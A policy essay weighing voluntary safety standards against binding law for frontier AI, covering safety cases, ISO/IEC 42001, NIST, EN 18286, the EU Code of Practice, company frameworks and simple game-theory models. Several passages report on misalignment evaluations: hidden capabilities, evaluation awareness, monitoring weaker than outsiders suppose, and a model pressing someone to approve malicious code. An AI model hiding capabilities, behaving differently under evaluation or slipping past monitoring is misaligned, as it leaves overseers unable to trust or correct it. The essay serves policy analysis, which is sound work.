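The policy writer Dean Ball argued in *Science, Standards, Laws* (2024) that it was premature to legislate when so little could be measured. Ball thinks that research should lead to standards, and standards to laws, and that lawmakers were wrongly starting with laws. Ball's examples included a US Senate proposal to make developers liable for any "cognizable harm" from their models, and a California bill that would have punished them when certain malicious uses caused $500 million in damage. Under such rules, a developer that had done nothing wrong might have to pay for someone else's misuse.

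Ball contrasts AI models with cars. If a driver's brakes fail despite proper maintenance, the manufacturer is probably liable, and courts can judge this fairly because detailed rules define a good brake. In one test, a light vehicle must make five consecutive stops from 60 miles per hour, slowing each time by at least 15 feet per second every second. Ball argues that nobody could write such a requirement for an AI model, since researchers don't know enough about how models work, how people use them or how they fail. Once NIST had produced good standards, a law could require developers in a given industry to follow them.

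Ball is right about the brake test. The statistics above would not let a legislature choose a defensible number for the safety of a frontier model. But a law can instead require a developer to produce evidence and give someone the power to reject it.

British law already requires safety cases in some dangerous industries. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and regulations made in 1992 require them for offshore oil and gas installations. The law sets a goal, and the company has to show how its own installation meets it. In general, the company must reduce each risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth.

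Feakins and colleagues also question whether a fixed code is the right goal for AI. They criticise a proposal to turn the arguments in AI safety cases into hard standards, because a safety case is supposed to change with the system and its surroundings.

The two approaches differ most in what developers can do while knowledge is still inadequate. Under Ball's sequence, they can keep releasing models, subject to existing law and the courts. A law requiring an approved safety case would make them wait until they could persuade a regulator. Such a law might keep harmless and useful models off the market, whereas Ball's sequence might allow the release of a dangerous one, and the courts can do little until it has hurt someone.

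A safety case can also fail in practice when a company writes it to justify a decision it has already made, which engineers call "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues see some of this danger in frontier AI, where most proposed safety cases focus on whether a finished model is fit for release. An aircraft engine is safe because of choices engineers made throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds at it are only part of the argument for its safety. For an AI model, the earlier choices would include what to leave out of the training data. The reasonable practicability rule is also hard to apply to a small chance of human extinction, since the harm would be so great that almost no precaution would seem too expensive.

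Nuclear engineers could also support their safety cases with physics. A civil reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb, because its core does not contain enough fissile material. Bloomfield and Rushby regard this kind of argument as much stronger than a calculation that an explosion is unlikely. AI developers have few such arguments, so a regulator would mostly have to judge test results and expert opinion. To do so, it would need its own independent experts. The Canadian government lacked such experts at the Quebec Bridge.

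Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, agrees with Ball that the science is immature but wants the eventual standards enforced on every company. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' present claims about losing control of AI are too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute. Cotra thinks the field lacks detailed public evidence about the risk and about how well each company's precautions work. A law could compel companies to publish some of that evidence well before anyone knew what a good standard would contain, and the published evidence would help develop the science that Ball is waiting for.

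### Can anything be safe without a standard?

The AI risk researcher David Manheim goes further than Ball, arguing that checking a model's safety is meaningless without an agreed standard of what counts as safe for a given use. Without one, nobody can say whether the model's test results are good enough.

One critic replied with the example of a car containing a metal rod that meets a safety standard. If the standard had never existed, the same rod would be just as strong and the car just as safe. The critic still thought it would be foolish to use the rod without a standard, since the driver would have no good reason to trust it.

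The objection is correct about the rod, but it doesn't refute the more useful part of Manheim's point. A standard changes what people are entitled to claim about a product, and it lets two inspectors reach the same verdict. But tests can also be informative without a pass mark. AISI could see without a standard that a model shouldn't press a stranger to approve malicious code, though it would need one to decide how rare such behaviour must be before a company may release the model.

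### What evaluators can measure now

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, resembles a safety case in form. Its section on misalignment supports an overall judgment with eight claims, with likelihoods expressed in words. For example, it says models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment that no one knows about is "very unlikely". The report lists evaluation awareness among its limitations.

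Verbal risk ratings are hard to compare over time. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues called the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* noted that the company's rating had risen from "very low" to "low". A bridge engineer who lowered the reliability index from 3.5 to 3 could calculate how many more failures to expect, but no one can make that calculation from a change in wording.

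METR reviewed the misalignment section in October, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

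The closest AI equivalent to the shortage of fissile material in a reactor is the argument that a model is not capable enough to cause serious harm. But someone has to measure the limit of its capabilities, and that limit keeps changing. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and the tasks could not establish an upper bound on its abilities, so METR had to rely partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

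The same difficulty affects estimates of how far AI can automate AI research, which could make capabilities grow much faster. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion of very low risk. Models had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests, so the report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

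METR saw extensive internal data for that second review, but readers could not check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. Much of it had more than one plausible interpretation.

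Anthropic could also have vetoed the October review, though it removed nothing and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. A state highway department that finds a mistake in a consultant's bridge design can refuse to build it. METR had no such power over the release of a model. A law could give that power to a public agency before anyone settles how to measure the risk.

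## What do today's AI safety standards require?

METR had no agreed pass mark for Anthropic's models. AI developers do have several published texts on managing dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help someone with little training build a biological weapon. For that hazard, a text could set the threshold at which the capability counts as dangerous, name a test, prescribe safeguards, fix an acceptable level of risk or require an outside check, but the main texts leave most of these decisions to the developer.

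### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a process standard for any organisation that develops or uses AI. The organisation must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess its risks and decide how to treat them. It must also consider how its systems could affect people and societies, including through foreseeable misuse. An annex lists possible controls, and the organisation must justify omitting any of them. The organisation must also audit itself, and its managers must review the results.

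A developer that followed this standard would have to consider the use of its model to make biological weapons, because that misuse is foreseeable. It would estimate the likelihood and the damage, compare them with its own criteria for acceptable risk, and record its decision. But the standard doesn't specify a biological test or limit what a model may be able to do. An outside certifier checks that the developer has criteria and applies them, much as an ISO 22000 food safety auditor checks a sausage maker's procedures. Because each developer sets its own criteria, two developers with identical models could make opposite decisions about release and both stay certified.

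The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023, is voluntary guidance. It has four parts: Govern (set policies and responsibilities), Map (work out where the system will operate and what could go wrong), Measure (assess those risks) and Manage (act on them). NIST deliberately did not set a level of tolerable risk, but it advises that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the developer can manage them. This is close to a limit, but the developer decides whether such risks are present.

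In 2024 NIST added a companion document on generative AI. The risks it lists include AI giving people help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction. The document suggests that developers set minimum thresholds for approving a release, but gives no figures. NIST runs no certification scheme for either document.

### The European quality-management standard

EN 18286 is the first European standard written to support the EU's AI Act. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026 and published it in July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the EU cited the standard in its Official Journal on 14 October. Companies that follow it are therefore now presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that it covers.

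EN 18286 sets requirements for a quality management system, including governance, documentation and control over an AI system's whole life cycle. It corresponds to Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which applies to providers of high-risk systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) gives hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk uses.

EN 18286 does little to reduce the biological risk from AI models. The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk based on what it is used for, and has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. A hiring tool built on a frontier model may need an EN 18286 quality system. That system would cover matters such as the tool's data quality and human oversight, but nobody would expect it to show whether the underlying model can help make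 a pathogen.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk have their own supporting text, the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that signatories can use the Code to demonstrate that they meet the Act's binding duties, while other developers must demonstrate compliance another way.

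The Code requires every signatory to address four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack; loss of control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Before putting a model on the market, the developer must write a framework that divides each risk into tiers based on measurable capabilities. At least one tier must be beyond what the developer's current models can do, and the developer must estimate when its models might reach that tier. It must also choose trigger points, such as an amount of training compute, for running lighter evaluations between the full ones.

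For biological weapons, the Code requires a threshold, tests and safeguards, but the developer designs all three. In an example framework from METR (2025), the developer compares its test results with its risk tiers, allows a safety margin for uncertainty, and goes ahead only if it deems the risk acceptable. The Code requires the developer to explain and justify its criteria for acceptable risk, but does not supply any.

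Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search for qualified evaluators and find none. This is a stronger outside check than certification under ISO/IEC 42001, because the evaluators test the model itself.

Most of the Code's exact figures are deadlines. A signatory has two days to report an incident that causes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Its most demanding requirement is much vaguer. In a later version of the example framework, METR highlights the duty to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the Code defines as one that "goes beyond best practice". In Schuett and colleagues' terms, this is a principle rather than a rule. The drafters don't have to rewrite the Code whenever testing methods improve, but a developer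 and a regulator could easily disagree about what the requirement means in a given year.

### Company frameworks

Companies were writing such frameworks before the EU asked for them. Sixteen companies promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish one, and four more joined later. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists twelve that had published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All the policies in METR's original study set capability thresholds, such as for help with biological weapons, and linked them to safeguards on public use and to security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

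Of these standards, the AI companies' own policies are the most specific about biological hazards. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 set a threshold at models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could do with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's policy at the time set its threshold at models that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make and use biological weapons.

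Someone has to turn these words into a measurement. In a 2025 trial of its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic asked volunteers to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. Anthropic decided it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold, so it applied the stronger safeguards, including filters to block dangerous answers and tighter security for the model's weights. The policy did not define what score counted as significant help, so Anthropic's staff had to judge, and another company could have read the same result differently.

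The thresholds also measure something narrower than risk. Conventional risk management combines how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is. A capability threshold describes what the model could do for an attacker, but not how many people would try or how many would fail for other reasons. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (February 2026) warns more generally that frontier safety practices often depart from established risk management and may undermine it. The paper also criticizes existing risk-management standards for AI, most of which predate frontier models and were written for narrow systems.

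### Which texts fix a measurable result?

ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 are process standards. The NIST framework has similar content but is only advisory, and the Code also mostly prescribes a process. None of them sets a performance standard for the biological hazard the way the 300 g limit does for bicycle helmets.

| Text | Capability threshold | Test | Safeguards | Acceptable risk | Outside check |
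|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None | None named | User chooses, and justifies omissions | User decides | Optional certification of the management system |
| NIST framework | None | Suggestions only | Suggestions only | User decides | None |
| EN 18286 | None for this hazard | None for this hazard | None for this hazard | None for this hazard | None for this hazard |
| EU Code, safety chapter | Required; developer sets it | Required; developer chooses it | Required; developer chooses them | Developer decides and must justify it | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
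| Company frameworks | Usually described in words | Company chooses | Company chooses | Company decides | Varies by company |

One company, xAI, did publish a number. Its framework of August 2025 allowed a model's release only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries", meaning requests it ought to refuse. Outsiders could check this if they had the questions. The limit is fairly weak, however. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 14 different requests would have about a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of getting at least one answer, although a single answer would be far from enough to build a weapon.

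China has gone furthest in putting numbers into a published standard. GB/T 45654-2025 covers 31 categories of risk in generative AI services and sets quantitative thresholds for evaluating them before release. A 2024 document that preceded it called for a model to refuse at least 95% of a bank of questions it should not answer, almost the same limit as xAI's. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it spells out what a binding regulation on generative AI requires. Zhang and colleagues point out that China's rules so far deal mainly with content and security, not catastrophe. Regulators can therefore write performance standards for AI when counting bad answers is enough, but they have not yet written them for the harm that people fear most from frontier models.

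In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, proposed a voluntary Chinese framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. One red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The framework also names tests, including WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could be useful for making a weapon. Everyone can use the same questions, which makes models easier to compare. But a high score shows only that a model knows the material, so evaluators must still judge whether a novice could succeed in a laboratory with the model's help.

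### What the UK and US institutes do

Government institutes could supply the missing tests and figures. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argued that they suit the job because they combine technical expertise with the standing of a public body. The paper considered three arrangements, from a group limited to the signatories of the Seoul declaration to one open to the whole world.

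In September 2026, the UK Prime Minister promised to work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable AI systems. The UK institute, AISI, took a step in this direction with a statement on 12 October. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their systems. The practices and controls it considers most urgent address risks that now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, likewise places the gaps in the cycle of training and evaluation.

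This emphasis exposes a weakness in any text that focuses on release. A model with dangerous biological knowledge is worth stealing before any customer can use it, so a check on the finished product comes too late to prevent theft. The EU Code's trigger points partly address this problem.

AISI hopes the practices it develops with companies "could later inform formal technical standards". It says it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

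The American counterpart has a new name and less independence. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, and NIST, the centre's parent institute, has adopted it too. NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017), which was given that title later, still lists the risk management framework.

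CAISSI mainly assesses new models, and OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* describes developers as CAISSI's partners in testing before release. Since June 2026 the government has also run a classified benchmarking process, according to CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*, a think-tank commentary. But CAISSI does not set a standard that models must meet. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISSI has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent director. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's.

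Two former officials said that the centre's staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. The Information had earlier reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics fear that political pressure or deference to the industry could alter the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to the president might bring it more money and influence. In either case, companies and foreign standards bodies can't build on test results they don't see.

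### Should standards bodies leave the frontier to others?

For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, the Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, using fairness in large language models as their case. They conclude that traditional bodies such as ISO should standardise well-established "trailing-edge" matters, mostly management and process. Faster organisations, such as AI safety institutes and industry consortia, should write the detailed technical specifications for "leading-edge" matters.

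An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. Faster procedures exist, but they involve less scrutiny, which makes it easier for companies to shape the standard in their own interests. A standard for AI evaluation can require a developer to test its model, but another document has to specify which questions to ask and how to score the answers. A standard for a shipping container, by contrast, can give the dimensions and required strength, which is all a manufacturer needs. Certifying a particular model is also awkward, because the certificate may lose its value at the next update. Several interviewees thought it made more sense to certify the organisation.

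Railway companies have a commercial reason to agree on a common gauge, because without one their trains cannot run on each other's tracks. AI products work without a common safety standard, so AI companies lack that incentive. Interviewees said that OpenAI, among others, was largely absent from the standards bodies. Some older technology companies were heavily involved. One interviewee contrasted well-paid experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society representatives who struggle to find five hours.

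The existing texts fit the proposed division quite well. ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 deal with management, and adding a chapter on virology would not improve them much and would soon be out of date. The detailed work on biological weapons is in company frameworks and in tests that institutes and laboratories have developed. Roberts and Ziosi also found that links between the standards bodies and the institutes were weak, and ISO/IEC 42001 does not direct developers to the institutes' tests.

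The newer organisations are not always faster, though. The EU's experts drafted the Code of Practice in less than a year. But the international network of government institutes was founded in 2024, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) records that it completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026. That gap of at least 18 months is as long as ISO's shortest schedule.

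Fairness may also be a poor guide to the biological hazard, and Roberts and Ziosi do not claim that it represents every area. Countries disagree about what is fair. One interviewee said that a system built to a common American test of discrimination in hiring would be illegal in Britain. Hardly any government wants novices to be able to make a pathogen, so an international body might agree more easily on the aim of preventing it. The details are harder to share, because a published test could help an attacker. That favours government institutes with access to secret information over both ISO and an industry consortium.

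The more serious gap is that neither ISO nor the EU Code sets an acceptable level of risk. ISO leaves that to the standard's user, and the EU Code leaves it to the developer. Roberts and Ziosi would leave technical details to the intermediaries, but the acceptable probability of a model helping to kill thousands of people is not a technical detail. An industry consortium could suggest a limit, but its members would be setting it for themselves. AISI has the expertise to propose a limit but no power to enforce it.

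## What are the strongest arguments for standards and for law?

Mueller and Yoo argue that companies have good reasons to follow safety standards voluntarily, which would make AISI's lack of legal power matter less. They call private standards the "second-best" way to govern AI because the ideal system they describe is out of reach. They compare standards with traditional regulation on architecture (who chooses the rules), expertise, agility and scale. Advocates of binding law focus on the people an unsafe model could hurt, who are often not the developer's customers and have no seat on a standards committee.

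### Should the market choose the rules?

If a regulator mandates a technical specification that contains mistakes, every company has to adopt them. Mueller and Yoo give the example of the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s and that gave law enforcement a way to read messages. The researcher Matt Blaze found serious security flaws in it. They did little harm because few companies adopted the chip, and the government abandoned it within a few years. If the government had required companies to use the chip, the flaws would have spread more widely.

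Private standards have to compete for users. Wi-Fi beat Bluetooth as the way to connect devices to local networks because it had better range and speed. Standards bodies compete too. In the mid-1990s Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, grew frustrated with how slowly the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) worked, so he and other developers set up a separate body for web standards. Industries can also write their own rules, so a maker of medical AI doesn't have to follow a standard meant for cars.

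A regulator could avoid the Clipper problem by requiring a result and leaving the method open. Mueller and Yoo reply that this works better for air pollution, where an inspector can measure emissions, than for AI. They think vaguer legal duties would be hardest on small firms, which can't afford experts to work out what the duties mean.

The market argument is weak where buyers can't see what they are getting, because competition rewards what buyers notice. A customer can tell that Wi-Fi is fast, but not whether a model would help a stranger make a pathogen. Mueller and Yoo concede that some standards cost companies money without any immediate benefit, and that companies may choose the standards body with the most lenient rules. Their main reply is that companies will adopt strict standards to avoid stricter laws. They cite research on corporate environmentalism by the economists Maxwell,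 Lyon and Hackett, which found some support for this. They add that negligence and discrimination law already apply to AI, and that the public would turn against a company that chose a weak standard when academics and civil society groups had written a stronger one.

Two of these three pressures come from the law. The threat of regulation works only if the government can find out that a standard is failing and companies believe it would act. A government that had let its regulatory expertise lapse could not make that threat. Mueller and Yoo accept much of this, since they want policymakers to serve as "ever-present backstops". Their proposal is therefore closer to keeping new law in reserve than to choosing standards over law.

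### Who knows enough to write the rules?

Companies know more about AI than governments do, and can outbid them for experts. Mueller and Yoo report salaries of up to $800,000 for people with new AI doctorates. Developers also see failures first, and can test whether a safeguard works in practice. Engineers who helped write a rule may apply it more conscientiously than engineers who were given it by an agency.

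The British government has managed to hire some of these people, however. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise in testing and evaluating AI, but warns that the institute will need to protect its access to talent. An agency can know less than the industry as a whole, provided it knows enough to understand the evidence a company submits and notice what is missing.

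Companies can also use their expertise to shape the rules in their favour. Mueller and Yoo admit that less expert participants may not notice when a technical choice favours industry, and that large firms employ people to work only on standards. They answer that public agencies have the same problem, citing a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups. They also expect chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and application companies to keep one another in check, because their interests differ. This is less reassuring for frontier safety than for a dispute over file formats, because chip makers and cloud providers earn more when developers train more models.

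If civil society groups make up 15% of a standards committee and most of them object to a draft, the committee may still declare a consensus, provided nearly everyone else agrees and has genuinely tried to meet the objections. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring a consensus within each class of participants instead. Companies could then no longer outvote civil society groups, but every class, including the AI developers, would have a veto. The committee therefore couldn't impose a safeguard that all the developers reject, whereas a legislature could.

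### Which can keep up with the technology?

Before issuing a rule, agencies usually have to consult the public, study the rule's effects and clear it with other agencies. This can take years, and updating the rule may mean repeating the whole process. Officials also tend to hear about technical developments late. European regulators spent more than a year drafting the AI Act on the assumption that each system would serve one purpose. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had 100 million users within two months, and lawmakers had to rework the draft to cover general-purpose models.

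Mueller and Yoo make a similar criticism of compute thresholds, which trigger stricter rules once a developer has used a certain amount of computation to train a model. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, set its at 10²⁶. The governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Four months later, a Chinese company released DeepSeek R1, which reportedly matched advanced Western models with far less training compute. Several commentators said that the bill's threshold would have been obsolete before it took effect.

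This is a good argument against fixing a number in a statute, but a weaker one against regulation, because a law can let an agency set the number and revise it. Both the Act and the bill provided for amendments, though through formal procedures. Standards bodies can also be slow, as ISO's schedules show. Mueller and Yoo concede that the fair procedures that give a standard its legitimacy also slow its development. A body can save time by taking majority votes or shortening the comment period, but then the groups with the fewest staff lose their say.

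A standards body can also move too early. In the 1980s ISO designed a full set of network protocols, called OSI, before engineers had tried them out, and many governments backed it. OSI turned out to be needlessly complicated. The IETF approved protocols only after seeing working versions, and its protocols prevailed on the internet. Mueller and Yoo conclude that AI standards should wait for proven methods, since a premature standard may create only an illusion of safety.

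They recognise the objection that people may come to harm during the wait, which is a serious one for frontier AI. When an experimental network protocol fails, messages go missing and engineers fix the protocol. Learning from failure in this way is too dangerous when a model could help someone start an epidemic. The wait may also become more dangerous as development speeds up. According to the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), AISI wrote to the UK Prime Minister on 29 November that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was accelerating development. At that speed, even a good standard or a good law could arrive too late.

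### Which works across borders?

A country's laws mostly apply only within its borders, while a company anywhere can adopt a private standard. Mueller and Yoo admit that AI needs common rules less than the internet did. But one set of rules would save companies from building a separate system for each market. They think a private standard is easier to achieve than a treaty, noting that governments have failed for years to agree on privacy and international data flows.

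The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee favours legislation, but legislation has the same problem. Most of the companies that develop the most advanced models are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. A British ban could keep a model off the British market, but it couldn't stop an American company from training it. Even that ban would be hard to enforce for open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves.

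A government with a large market can influence practices beyond its borders. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe how the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, changed practices around the world because it covered foreign organisations and carried large fines. A foreign developer risks less by ignoring a voluntary standard than by ignoring a law like this.

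International rivalry also affects private standards bodies. Mueller and Yoo cite a *Wall Street Journal* report about 3GPP, which writes standards for mobile networks. When a Huawei representative stood for a leadership post, other Chinese companies' delegates reportedly had to show proof that they had voted as required. Mueller and Yoo still expect such interference to be worse if governments formally control the process.

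### Costs that fall on other people

An economic argument for law is that developers may not have to pay for all the harm their models cause, which weakens their financial incentive to prevent it. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $10 million and prevents an expected $50 million of harm. If the developer would have to pay for only $5 million of that harm, perhaps because most victims could never trace it to the model, the safeguard loses the company $5 million, even though society would be $40 million better off with it.

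The negligence suits that Mueller and Yoo rely on would close this gap if victims could win them easily. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), another report from the UK Parliament, gives reasons to doubt that they can. People often don't know that an AI system has affected them, and the system is too opaque to show why it produced a result. Many laws may apply, but the Joint Committee found them patchy and confused, which leaves some people without redress. The report deals mainly with matters such as discrimination and privacy.

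Supporters of standards can reply that stronger liability would solve this without a regulator. If the developer had to pay the full $50 million, it would buy the safeguard without being told to, and a published standard would help a court decide whether the developer had been careful. But stronger liability requires a change in the law, and it still fails when the damage exceeds what the developer owns.

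### A race between two companies

Competition can lead even a cautious company to skimp on safety. In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), a set of policy proposals, Microsoft says that people should stop accepting a race that has no clear finish line and no rules. A simple game with invented numbers shows why companies may not slow down by themselves. Two companies, A and B, each decide whether to spend money on safety, and the table gives their profits, with A's first.

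| | B spends on safety | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A spends on safety** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **A skips it** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B spends, A earns 6 by skipping and 4 by spending. If B skips, A earns 2 by skipping and nothing by spending. A therefore earns 2 more by skipping whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. So both skip and earn 2 each, though they would have earned 4 each if both had spent.

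Now let a regulator fine any company that it catches skipping. If p is the chance of detection and F is the fine, a company that skips expects to lose p × F. Skipping pays until:

p × F > 2

With a fine of 10 and a 10% chance of detection, the expected loss is only 1, so both companies still skip spending on safety. A standard can raise the chance of detection by establishing which tests a careful company would run. Without that agreement, an inspector may struggle to tell a careful company from a careless one. If a standard test raised the chance to 30%, the expected loss would be 3, and both companies would spend. But a voluntary standard comes with no fine, and without a fine even certain detection would not change the companies' decisions.

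The legislature could instead leave detection at 10% and raise the fine above 20, as long as the company could pay it. Wasi and colleagues note that the EU AI Act's fines go up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Whether fines of this size are enough to deter a company depends on how much it gains by not complying and how often anyone would catch it.

Voluntary standards can do better than this simple game suggests, for two reasons. First, customers can punish a company too. If losing a certificate cost it business worth 3, it would comply once the chance of detection was above two thirds. Second, the companies may face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each spends on safety only as long as the other does. A company that skips this spending then gains 2 once but loses 2 in every later round, because its profit falls from 4 to 2. If there is always at least an even chance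 of another round, it expects to lose at least as much as it gains, so cooperation can hold without any law. A standard would help by letting each company check on the other.

This arrangement breaks down if a company thinks the next model will decide the race, because it then has no later rounds to worry about. It also gets harder to maintain as more companies join. The table shows only the companies' profits, not the effects on everyone else. Two companies that cooperated perfectly would choose the level of safety best for themselves, which could be too low for the public.

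### How a weak law can lower safety

In the game, the law applies to the company that decides how much to spend on safety. But real developers often supply a model to another business, which adapts it for a particular use. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to these businesses, which often have less money and power and are not best placed to spot risks.

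Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use a mathematical model to show why it matters whether the law regulates the developer of a general-purpose AI or the specialist that adapts it for a particular field. In the model, a regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for the specialist, the developer or both. The developer then builds the technology to some level of safety and performance, and the specialist improves on it. The two companies share the revenue on terms they bargained over beforehand.

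Their main result is that a weak safety minimum that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than no regulation would. The developer knows the specialist must meet the minimum anyway, so it can cut its own spending and let the specialist make up the difference.

A much simpler version, again with invented numbers, shows how this happens. It leaves out performance and assumes the two companies split the revenue evenly. Buyers pay more for a safer product, so each company earns 2 for every unit of safety in the final product. Supplying x units costs a company x². With no regulation, each supplies 1 unit, because any further safety would add more to its costs than to its revenue. The product has 2 units of safety, and each company makes a profit of 2 × 2 − 1² = 3.

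Then the regulator requires the specialist to sell a product with at least 1.8 units of safety. The developer now supplies nothing, so the specialist has to provide all 1.8 units, at a cost of 3.24. The specialist makes 3.6 − 3.24 = 0.36, which is just enough to stay in business, and the developer makes 3.6 without spending anything. Safety has fallen from 2 units to 1.8. In this example, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 has this effect, while a lower one changes nothing.

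Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari also found that stronger rules for both companies can leave both better off. In the simple example, the regulator could require at least 1.2 units from the developer and 2.4 in the final product. Each company then supplies 1.2 units and makes 4.8 − 1.44 = 3.36, more than the 3 it made without regulation. Each would have been willing to do more if it could rely on the other to do the same, and the law requires both to do so.

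The model assumes penalties strict enough that the companies obey the rules, which would be hard to achieve for a regulator that may not know how to measure safety. It also assumes that the specialist can make up for what the developer leaves out. This is doubtful for some frontier risks, since a company that makes hospital software can do little to stop thieves from stealing the underlying model and misusing it. The result also depends on buyers caring about safety to some degree, because otherwise the developer would have no safety spending to cut. The result is a reason to avoid weak rules that cover only the uses of AI, but it gives no reason to prefer a voluntary standard, because a standard for specialists could backfire in the same way if their customers insisted on it.

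### Who decides, and who can say no?

Mueller and Yoo accept that technical standards contain value judgments. A test for bias, for example, implies a view about how much risk of discrimination is acceptable. They would bring more interests into the standards committees, if necessary with public money for groups that can't afford to take part. Members of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee think that a government that answers to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept, and that experts should inform those decisions. Voters can't remove a standards committee that accepts too much risk, as they can a government.

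Democratic authority doesn't guarantee good decisions. A minister may know little about the subject, or may refuse a useful model because the public would notice a disaster more than a delayed cure. An elected government also represents only its own voters, although a pandemic that began with one country's model would spread to others. These problems are reasons to give the minister good advice and a published method for measuring the risk, but they are weak grounds for leaving the decision to the company that profits from the release.

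The clearest difference between standards and law is that law can stop a release. A certifier can refuse a certificate, but the company can still release the model without one. The Committee notes that AISI depends on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee it access to a model before release or news of an incident. If AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, nothing obliges the company to act.

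Many of the ten gaps the Committee lists in the UK's arrangements are missing powers of this kind. The Committee did not sort the gaps by instrument, but they can be roughly divided that way.

| Gap listed by the Committee | What a standard could supply | What the law would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
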